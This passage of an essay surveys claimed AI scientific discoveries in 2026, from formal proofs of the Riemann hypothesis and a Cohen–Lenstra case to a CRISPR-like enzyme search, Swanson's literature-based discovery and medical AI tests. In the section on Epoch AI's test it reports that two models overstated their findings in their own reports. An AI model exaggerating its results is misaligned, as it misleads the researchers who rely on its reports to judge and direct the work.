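The Lean community blog lists four requirements for certifying the proof. First, the formal statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's mathematical library already contained a version that experts had vetted. Second, the code had to compile, and dozens of people compiled it. Third, the theorem at the end had to be identical to the one in the library, which two separate tools confirmed. Fourth, the reasoning had to be valid, and several independent programs checked it. Two of those programs have been proved never to accept a false proof.

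Human understanding of the proof is well behind. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument himself and decided not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within days, Luke Sernau and collaborators had cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Given how quickly it is shrinking, the proof may well become readable. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it leaves thirteen of the steps it depends on unproved in that style.

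According to Williams, Tao had told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's chain of theta lifts may turn out to be such a connection, but nobody can say until more people have understood it.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. For example, if one adds the square root of −5 to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often class groups of various kinds should occur.

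One of Cohen and Lenstra's predictions concerns the number of class group elements whose fifth power is the identity. This number is always a power of five, such as 1, 5 or 25, and they predicted that it averages exactly 2 across all the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) covers the proof, which Google DeepMind released on December 2.

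The Chinese report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how little progress people had made. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had settled the matching statement for three in 1971. For five, the best result was a bound from 2000 on the total for all systems up to size X. This bound grew like X^(5/4), but an average of 2 requires a total proportional to X. With X at a trillion, the bound allowed an average about a thousand times too large.

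The proof came from Cogentic, a system of cooperating AI agents that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, the only human collaborator, guided Cogentic and used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. According to DeepMind, Cogentic produced the original discovery and the later advances. It also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which verified them. Unlike Alpöge's proof, this one came with papers that mathematicians can read, 261 pages in all.

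"Guided" could mean that Pagano chose the problem and encouraged the system to continue, or that he steered it away from dozens of dead ends. An earlier version of Aletheia needed somebody to sort its output. It got most of its answers wrong in a trial on 700 open problems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. If Cogentic can now reject its own bad ideas, the discovery is largely its own. DeepMind's description suggests that it can but does not establish it. A published log of Pagano's instructions would settle the question.

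### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

CRISPR is a defence system that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR.

CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had directed the search more closely than Anthropic's account suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that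 its biology team could not see them.

The dispute is about whether the finding was new, whether Claude found it independently, and who made the search succeed. The finding was new to the published literature but, if Mestre is right, not to everyone. If Anthropic is right about its data, Claude rediscovered something that a specialist team had needed its own research to find, which is good evidence of ability whoever deserves the credit. Mestre's suspicion weakens the case for crediting Claude most on the last question, because if Anthropic's biologists told the agents where to look and what a promising system would look like, the biologists took the decisive steps.

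The result also does not yet meet the condition of importance. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and a pattern in a database can be real without being important. The result may still become a discovery, but biologists will need laboratory experiments to find out whether the pattern matters.

### Inventing methods for AI research

The cases so far began with an announced success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI instead started with a recent human invention, a better method of training AI models, and asked two models that had never seen it to come up with something as good. This is close to the test that Thomas Wolf suggested. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their findings in their reports.

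Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. This is surprisingly poor, since their training data already described the method and they did not have to invent anything. The test will also be hard to repeat, because each new model's training data will cover more of the inventions that testers might use.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had worked on the questions then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits Epoch AI's experience, in which models carried out research competently but drew poor conclusions from it.

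General intelligence alone can't explain why Fable 5 did badly in Epoch AI's test while the Fable family helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in the same year.

### Why mathematics came first

The likeliest explanation is that AI succeeds most where somebody has already posed the question and a proposed answer is cheap to check. Cheap checks make reinforcement learning practical, and they allow a system that is usually wrong to keep trying. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

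1 − 0.995^k

With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%. If each attempt needs a $100 experiment, a $2,000 budget covers only 20 attempts, and the chance is below 10%. The same system would therefore seem far more capable in a field where it can make more attempts.

Recent work in physics fits this account. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that physicists are contesting it, and no program can determine who is right. That month Astra also did most of the detailed proof work on a way of defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. Nathaniel Craig, who supplied the strategy, considers it an answer in principle far more than in practice.

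Four of the cases fit less well.

The unit distance proof had no computer check at first, so mathematicians had to read it, which takes more time and effort than running a program. But agreement on the verdict seems to matter more than automation. Specialists can usually agree on whether a proof works, whereas they may argue for years about a theory of gravity.

The Jacobian counterexample is easy to check, but Tao's count of the terms that had to cancel suggests that blind trial and error would never have found it. Easy checking can only explain how a good guess gets recognised, so the AI must have had some sense of where to look, or got it from the people working with it.

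Another awkward case is a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic announced in August 2026. Staff had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic says the attempt produced a new result as an unintended by-product, which Claude offered to write up as a paper. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. So Claude can make progress on a question nobody gave it. But mathematicians had already been working to raise that bound, so Claude only had to notice that it could do better, without having to invent a question and persuade anyone to care about the answer.

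Epoch AI's test is the most serious difficulty for this explanation. The question was clear and the result was a number, yet the models failed. Part of the reason is that each experiment takes money and time, so they could not try thousands of ideas. Their exaggerated reports suggest another weakness, because a researcher who misreads results will choose the wrong experiment next. The explanation holds only if "cheap" covers all the money and time needed to judge each idea accurately. The result may also be out of date, since Epoch AI could not fairly give newer models the same test.

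Some of the pattern may reflect what companies choose to do and announce. They have aimed their strongest systems at famous mathematical problems, which was one of the Fields medallists' complaints, and they don't announce most of their failures. Biological discoveries also take longer to confirm than mathematical ones. If Claude's enzymes turn out in 2028 to be important, biology was not as far behind mathematics in 2026 as it seemed.

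The table shows which of the six conditions each case meets. People set the task in every case, so an AI that chooses its own important questions remains a much higher bar than the discovery-level milestone.

| Case | New | True and checkable | Important | AI chose the question | Decisive steps were the AI's | People understand it | Reaches the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
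| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Mostly | Probably |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Not yet | As a joint discovery |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Too early to say | Probably |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Disputed | Partly, function unknown | Unknown | No | Disputed | No | Not yet |
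| Epoch AI's training method | Unknown | Overstated | No | No | Yes, but too weak | Not applicable | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two questions | Unknown | Rejected by experts | No | No | Yes, but rejected | Not applicable | No |

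## The argument from unconnected medical facts

In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorized so much human knowledge had made no new connection leading to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure.

Taken literally, the example fails, because if two things both cause a symptom, neither of them cures it. A cure needs opposite effects: the disease raises the level of something in the body, and the treatment lowers it. With that repair, Patel's argument has four premises:

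- Useful medical links exist that nobody has noticed, although the facts behind them are in print.
- People can find these links by reading, without doing an experiment.
- A mind that held both facts would notice the link.
- Language models hold both facts.

If all four premises were true, models should have found some cures by 2023, but Patel knew of none. Either a premise is false, or models had found real links that nobody had recognised.

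Amodei admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't really have an answer. He said models already drew the connections an ordinary person would draw, but weren't yet skilled enough for big discoveries. He expected biology to suit them, because discoveries there depend on knowing a great many facts, and he thought they were "just on the cusp" of putting those facts together.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

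The best evidence for the first two premises is decades older than ChatGPT. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago was a mathematician and information scientist, not a doctor. Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that Swanson believed specialists who never read each other's journals leave "undiscovered public knowledge" between their fields. His work founded literature-based discovery, the search for new hypotheses by linking published findings that nobody has yet connected.

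Swanson's method connects a treatment, A, to a disease, C, through something they both affect, B. His first case, in 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers tighten until the blood stops flowing. The search went roughly as follows:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's syndrome (C) for changes in patients' bodies. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, he found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together too readily.
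2. He searched for articles about these blood factors (B) whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. They showed that fish oil in the diet (A) makes blood thinner, red cells more flexible and platelets less likely to clump.
3. Since nobody had connected the two sets of articles, he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Researchers call this open discovery, because Swanson started with only the disease. In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects a particular treatment and looks for mechanisms that would explain how it could work. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats the fish oil search in this easier form. The titles of the Raynaud's articles contained 4,554 different terms, and those of the fish oil articles contained 1,059. The two sets shared only 27, including "blood viscosity" and "platelet aggregation". A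 computer can therefore do most of the narrowing, but a person still has to pick out the few terms that matter.

A shared term also doesn't show whether a treatment would help or harm. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025), a survey of the field, accidentally reverses both facts, saying that Raynaud's patients have thin blood and that fish oil thickens it. The errors cancel out, so it still follows that fish oil would help. With only one of them, the same reasoning would imply that fish oil makes the disease worse.

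*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports an encouraging early trial. Researchers randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and timed how long their fingers withstood cold. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

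A later meta-analysis, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covers three trials of essential fatty acids for Raynaud's and finds no significant difference from the control treatments. Swanson's idea was reasonable and did well in one small trial, but it is still uncertain whether the treatment works. Kastrin and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that clinical research confirmed his hypothesis.

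### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second case has held up better. In 1988 he described eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. Magnesium blocks a channel through which nerve cells excite one another, so people with too little of it may have overactive nerves, which is one mechanism that researchers now consider plausible.

But others had suggested the treatment before Swanson. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011), he recalls that a German book of 1967 had briefly reported success with magnesium injections, in a passage of six sentences. In 1973 a doctor named Vosgerau published an article about ten migraine patients whose attacks had stopped quickly after such injections. Other researchers cited it twice in 15 years. In the decade after Swanson drew attention to it and two other early papers, about 57 articles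 cited them, and all but two of those also cited Swanson. He guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody knew how magnesium could affect migraine. If so, Swanson's main contribution was to give doctors reasons to take a known result seriously.

Trials of magnesium for migraine disagree, though on balance they favour it. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a 2026 review, covers two trials from 1996. In one, attacks fell by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with a placebo, while the other found no difference. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2015 review found only limited evidence but a 2016 meta-analysis found a benefit. It also describes a study of magnesium infusions in which relief lasted at least a day for 86% of patients with low magnesium and 16% of the others. If magnesium mainly helps people who lack it, trials could easily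 disagree depending on whom they enrolled.

The magnesium case is fairly good evidence that published research contains valuable links nobody has used, but it is hard to say how many more there are. According to Bekhuis, researchers mostly tested new methods by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's findings, partly because the field had no other agreed standard. Ten years after Swanson's first paper, two researchers reviewed the field and could find nobody else who had confirmed or extended his work. Later programs did propose new links, such as the drug thalidomide for chronic hepatitis C, but testing them had to wait until an experimenter took an interest.

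Both cases also limit the second premise. Swanson could find a hypothesis by reading, but only trials could show whether the treatment worked.

### Why noticing a link is not enough

Anyone who had memorised the whole medical literature would also see many links that look promising but lead nowhere. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the index that medical librarians use, which make more than 300 million pairs. He searched article titles for 846 random pairs and found no article for 789 of them. The lack of an article connecting a substance to a disease is therefore normal, and is little evidence of an undiscovered cure.

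The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a model considers a million candidate links, of which 1 in 10,000 is real. That makes 100 real links. The model catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 1% of the rest:

real links passed: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false links passed: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

The model returns 10,089 candidates, and fewer than 1% of them are real. An expert who spent an hour on each would need about five working years to review them all, not counting any trials.

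In general, if p is the share of candidates that are real, s the share of real links that the model catches, and f the share of false links that it wrongly passes, then the share of real links among its results is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more of the real links. If the model caught all 100 real links, the share of flagged links that are real would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

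| False links wrongly passed | Number of false links returned | Share of results that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Better starting candidates help just as much. If 1 in 100 candidates were real, the original model would return about 9,000 real links and 9,900 false ones. Swanson improved his odds by starting with abnormalities that doctors had already measured in patients' blood.

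The calculation weakens Patel's third premise. A person with a perfect memory might well notice that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's, but would also notice thousands of equally plausible treatments that don't work. The calculation also means that models may already have suggested treatments that work, but nobody would have had a good reason to test them among so many false suggestions.

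### Tests of language models

Swanson's own cases can't show whether a language model is able to find such links, because any large model was trained on many discussions of fish oil and Raynaud's. In 2006, Bekhuis suggested the fairer method of giving a program only the literature up to a certain date and checking whether it predicts what researchers found afterwards. For a language model, that date has to come after its training data ends.

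The most direct test of the third premise gives a model both facts. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) took papers that combined the ideas of two earlier ones, gave models summaries of the two earlier papers, and asked for the insight that joined them. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which means its answers were usually on the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well.

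Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on some of the test papers, but that should have raised its scores, so leaked answers can't explain why they were low. However, the scoring was strict, because two papers can lead to several good ideas and only the published one counted. The test covered fields such as computer science, physics and quantitative biology, but not clinical medicine. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model to produce insights closer to the published ones, and it beat Gemini 3 Pro's score by 34%, even though its training papers came from only one field. That suggests models can learn to combine papers better, although the small model may partly have learned to predict what researchers usually do next.

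In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their test from biology papers that entered the PubMed database after the models' release, to guard against leaks. They turned about 8,000 abstracts from December 2025 and January 2026 into questions. The better models scored above 90% on textbook biology but poorly on the new findings. For example, when asked how a compound called brusatol slows stomach cancer, one model listed the usual ways such drugs work and missed the actual mechanism.

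That example shows a weakness in the test. Researchers had found that brusatol binds to a particular enzyme, which may have been impossible to predict from reading alone. A low score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could find a link like Swanson's, where both facts are already in print. Preprints may also have made some of the findings public months before PubMed listed them, though this would have raised the scores.

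Models seem to be particularly bad at judging which ideas will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests six leading models in eight sciences, with questions dated relative to the models' training data. The models often identified a plausible mechanism behind a future advance, but did little better than chance at judging whether the advance was feasible. In terms of the screening calculation, they are good at producing candidates but bad at rejecting false ones. Giving them more of the earlier literature reduced the problem but did not remove it.

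In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how easily leaks can make a model's judgment look good. They asked six open models which drug targets, the molecules that drugs act on, would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a target that did enter a trial above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. All the trials began after the models' training data ended.

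| Model | No added evidence | Evidence from before the decision | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.851 |

The large gain in the last column is mostly spurious, because the newest evidence usually included a record of the trial that the model had to predict. Without that record, the models did about as well as a simple count of how often each target had already been in trials for related diseases, which scored 0.754. The test also measured only what drug companies would try, and not whether it would work. Siu and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models and allowed only yes-or-no answers without written reasoning, so newer systems might do much better.

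Better access to the literature may not be enough. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with those in papers from 2026. Two models from 2025, which could not have seen the papers, had a 26% match on ideas, while models released in 2026 had only a 14% match. Both results were far below the human level. The newer models were better at finding the literature that the papers cited, so a lack of relevant reading doesn't explain their lower score on ideas.

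Results from more specialised programs are more hopeful. *Hakken* (2026) cuts off the scientific literature at 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 and ranks links that researchers might report later. Adding a language model helped the program find more of the later discoveries for every cutoff except 1990. But the model may have learned of those discoveries in training, so such a gain is convincing only if its training data also ends at the cutoff date.

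### Proposed answers to Patel's question

In 2023 an economics blogger joked that models had made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". When the blogger reprinted the question on Marginal Revolution in February 2025, tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously, and the blogger found this less clear. But most questions are about things the user already suspects are connected. Someone who asks whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's has already thought of the connection, which is the hard part.

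The essayist Gwern Branwen offers another answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People sometimes have ideas while their minds wander, but a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He therefore proposes a background loop in which a program picks two stored facts at random, one model looks for a surprising connection between them, and a second model rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program saves the best ideas and can use them in later pairs. Branwen guesses that this might multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20, which few users would pay for an occasional insight.

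The quality of the second model's ratings may be a bigger problem than the cost. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If checking a pair cost a hundredth of a cent, checking them all would cost $50 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if the second model wrongly passed 1% of the useless pairs, the company would have about five billion bad ideas to sort through. Branwen relies on the principle that judging an idea is easier than having it. That is true of a pun, because anyone can tell at once whether it is funny, but the only way to judge a treatment reliably is to try it on patients.

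A lack of prompting is also a weaker explanation now than in 2023, because companies can leave hundreds of agents searching for most of a day, as Anthropic did when it looked for new enzymes.

Branwen also points out that models stop learning once their training ends. He compares them to people who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. Patel made a similar complaint about AI at work in an essay quoted in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), writing that a model can pick up his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends. This forgetting is a serious handicap in a job and in any research that builds on months of failed experiments, but it explains less about Swanson's kind of discovery, which combines facts already in print. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that a model can make a major discovery without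 permanently learning from each attempt.

Another possibility is that models know both facts but recall them only when something in the prompt points to them. A question about Raynaud's tends to bring up what people usually write about Raynaud's, and before 1986 that did not include fish oil. If so, a model's memory is least useful when the relevant facts come from unconnected fields. Branwen notes that models can come very close to a real insight when someone gives them the right hints, which fits this explanation.

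Models may also fail to recall what they have read. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can tell real citations from invented ones, distinguishes what a model has seen in training from what it can reliably recall. Even a model with training data up to June 2025 did badly on recent papers. So Patel's fourth premise is probably true of facts that thousands of texts repeat, such as fish oil's effect on the blood, but it is much less certain for six sentences in a German book from 1967.

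Recall doesn't seem to be the whole problem, though, because models also struggle when they are given the facts or can look them up. In *GIANTS*, the models were given both papers and still usually missed the connection. Yang and colleagues found that letting a model search the earlier literature did not by itself significantly improve its performance.

The last answer is that people hardly ever make such connections either. Patel's moderately intelligent person with a perfect memory is imaginary, so nobody knows what such a person would notice. Real doctors overlooked a treatment for migraine that was stated in the title of a medical article. Swanson found his links by deliberately searching for them with the help of databases, rather than noticing them in passing. A defender of Patel could reply that no doctor has read more than a tiny part of the literature, so a model that has read most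 of it should do far better than any of them. That is reasonable if people are limited by how much they can read. But if the difficulty is deciding which of many plausible links deserves a trial, a larger memory adds candidates without making the decision easier.

### How far the question still stands

Patel's original complaint, that AI had made no new connection leading to a discovery, is out of date. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem was very close to what Swanson did, since specialists already knew the number theory and the geometry, and the new step was to join them. It is strong evidence that language models can connect distant fields.

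The remaining question is narrower and concerns medicine. The most likely answer is the cost of checking, which also helps explain why mathematics came first. Doctors need a trial to find out whether a proposed connection works, so if a model proposes a thousand bad treatments and one good one, testing them all is too expensive. Amodei's answer, that models lacked skill, may have been right in 2023 and may still be partly right, because a more skilled model would reject more of the bad treatments. The tests suggest that models were still poor at this in early 2026, but they don't cover the strongest models available in December.

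The lack of a confirmed cure is also weak evidence about those newest models, because treatments take years to test. Researchers reported a trial of fish oil three years after Swanson proposed it, and two decades later the evidence was still inconclusive. If a model had found an equally good link in the summer of 2026, doctors would probably not yet have finished the first trial.

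## What would show that an AI had a medical insight

People often confuse three medical abilities. An AI might work out that a patient with a persistent cough has histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. It might tell a doctor how to treat histoplasmosis. Or it might notice that a drug for an unrelated disease should also kill the fungus, which nobody had suspected. Only the last would be a cross-domain medical insight. Doctors usually already know the answers to diagnostic and other medical questions, so an examiner can mark the AI's work within hours.

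### Diagnosing a patient

In June 2025 Microsoft presented a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence". Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The diagnostician, a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

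Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. They rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to needless expense and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

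| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the panel mainly saved money. The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they could not look anything up. A bigger problem is that every patient in the test was ill. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone would lose no points for it here, but in an ordinary clinic it would send healthy people for biopsies.

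Even a perfect score would not show a medical insight, because the right answer is whatever the original doctors had already concluded. Don Swanson had a medical insight when he connected magnesium with migraine, but he was not a doctor and would probably have scored close to zero on the same test.

A diagnostic system can still lead to a discovery. In an essay on AI in biomedicine, Reis-Filho and Chang describe a model that learned to recognise a type of breast cancer in which the gene CDH1 has stopped working. The model sometimes predicted this fault in tumours without the usual mutations. It was the researchers who decided that these apparent errors were worth explaining, and they found that the gene had often failed in other ways, such as through a chemical change that switches it off.

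### Answering questions and treating patients

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, includes a survey of eight studies comparing AI with doctors. AI did better on the main measures in all of them. In one, OpenAI's o1 model gave a second opinion on 76 real emergency cases and got the diagnosis exactly or nearly right 67.1% of the time, against 55.3% for doctors. In another, GPT-4 scored 92% for its reasoning about six written cases, while doctors scored 74% alone and only 76% with GPT-4's help.

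Most of the eight studies used simulated patients or tidy case histories. One exception, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), tested an emergency-department agent on old hospital records. The agent diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for doctors. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España (2026) thought most of this lead came from conditions with clear test results.

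Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee safe advice either. In NOHARM, a benchmark included in the survey, 31 language models gave recommendations about real requests from family doctors to specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) therefore call for tests of an agent's reasoning and the safety of its process, as well as its final answers.

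These tests are important for a hospital considering AI. But none of the eight studies tested whether AI could find a cause or treatment new to medicine, so none of their results could count as an insight.

### From an idea to a treatment

A new medical link has to pass through five stages before it helps many people, and each stage gives different evidence about the AI and the treatment.

| Stage | What success shows about the AI | What it shows about the treatment |
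|---|---|---|
| A specific, dated hypothesis | It can propose something that an experiment could refute | Nothing yet |
| A search finds no earlier publication | It probably did not repeat somebody else's idea | Nothing yet |
| Laboratory tests agree | It was right about cells, tissue or animals | It affects the disease process outside a patient |
| A controlled trial succeeds | It was right about patients | It works better than the alternative in the trial |
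| Doctors adopt it | The link was useful as well as true | Its benefits justify the cost and side effects |

Most of the evidence that an AI had an original idea comes from the hypothesis and the search, because a successful trial would look the same no matter who suggested the drug.

The search is difficult because it has to cover patents, trial registries and papers in other languages, and it should include drugs of the same class as well as the exact drug. As with attempted proofs, it also matters whether the AI or a person picked the successful candidate from a long list.

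One success says little about an AI's judgment. Suppose an ordinary source of ideas produces treatments that work in 10% of trials, and an AI with real insight produces treatments that work in 30%. A single successful trial is then three times as likely if the AI has real insight. If ten of its ideas go to trial and four succeed, the ratio is

(0.3/0.1)⁴ × (0.7/0.9)⁶ ≈ 18

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why the failures matter. If a company reported only the four successes, almost any source of ideas would look impressive.

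### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google system in which AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that the hypotheses' tournament ratings rose as the system spent longer on a problem. But those ratings are the system's own judgments. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary models on 11 problems, Co-Scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36. Ranking the four at random would give an average of 2.5, so its lead was small.

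The researchers then had Co-Scientist match some 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its highest-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five for laboratory testing. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, and one of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, was effective at very low concentrations. However, other researchers had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients in a phase II trial, a mid-sized test of whether a drug works, and it did little for them. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, which may be a new strategy, but the link between the drug and leukaemia was already known.

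Gottweis and colleagues also asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and only KIRA6 had much effect. The researchers measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
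| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |

The Co-Scientist paper highlights the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, which is promising. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose strong enough to treat those cancers might do more damage to healthy cells. The idea was also only partly new. Researchers studying this leukaemia had already looked at the protein that KIRA6 blocks, and Co-Scientist itself rated the proposal as moderately novel.

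Its proposal for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, looks more like a connection between distant fields, though the general link had been reported more than 20 years earlier. Drugs aimed at two of its three top-ranked targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine, and Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. In 1999, other researchers had reported that trichostatin A, a drug of the same class, suppressed the rat liver cells that form scar tissue. The particular choice of vorinostat may still have been useful.

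Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. Its output alone is therefore not enough to establish that an idea is new.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, has a better case for originality. It targeted dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed. This process, phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease.

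In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system only the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and ranked increasing phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow material, as the most promising target. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs. The researchers tested its top five and found that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the best of the ten tested was ripasudil, a glaucoma medicine already approved in Japan. Like Y-27632, ripasudil blocks the ROCK family of proteins.

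Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found that the drug helped, but the size of the effect matters in deciding whether a trial is worth the money. Anyone using laboratory results as evidence of an AI's insight should therefore want an independent analysis.

How new was the idea? Robin's literature search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human retinal cells, and other papers had connected poor phagocytosis with macular degeneration. Joining the two is very close to what Swanson did. But people had come near the same link:

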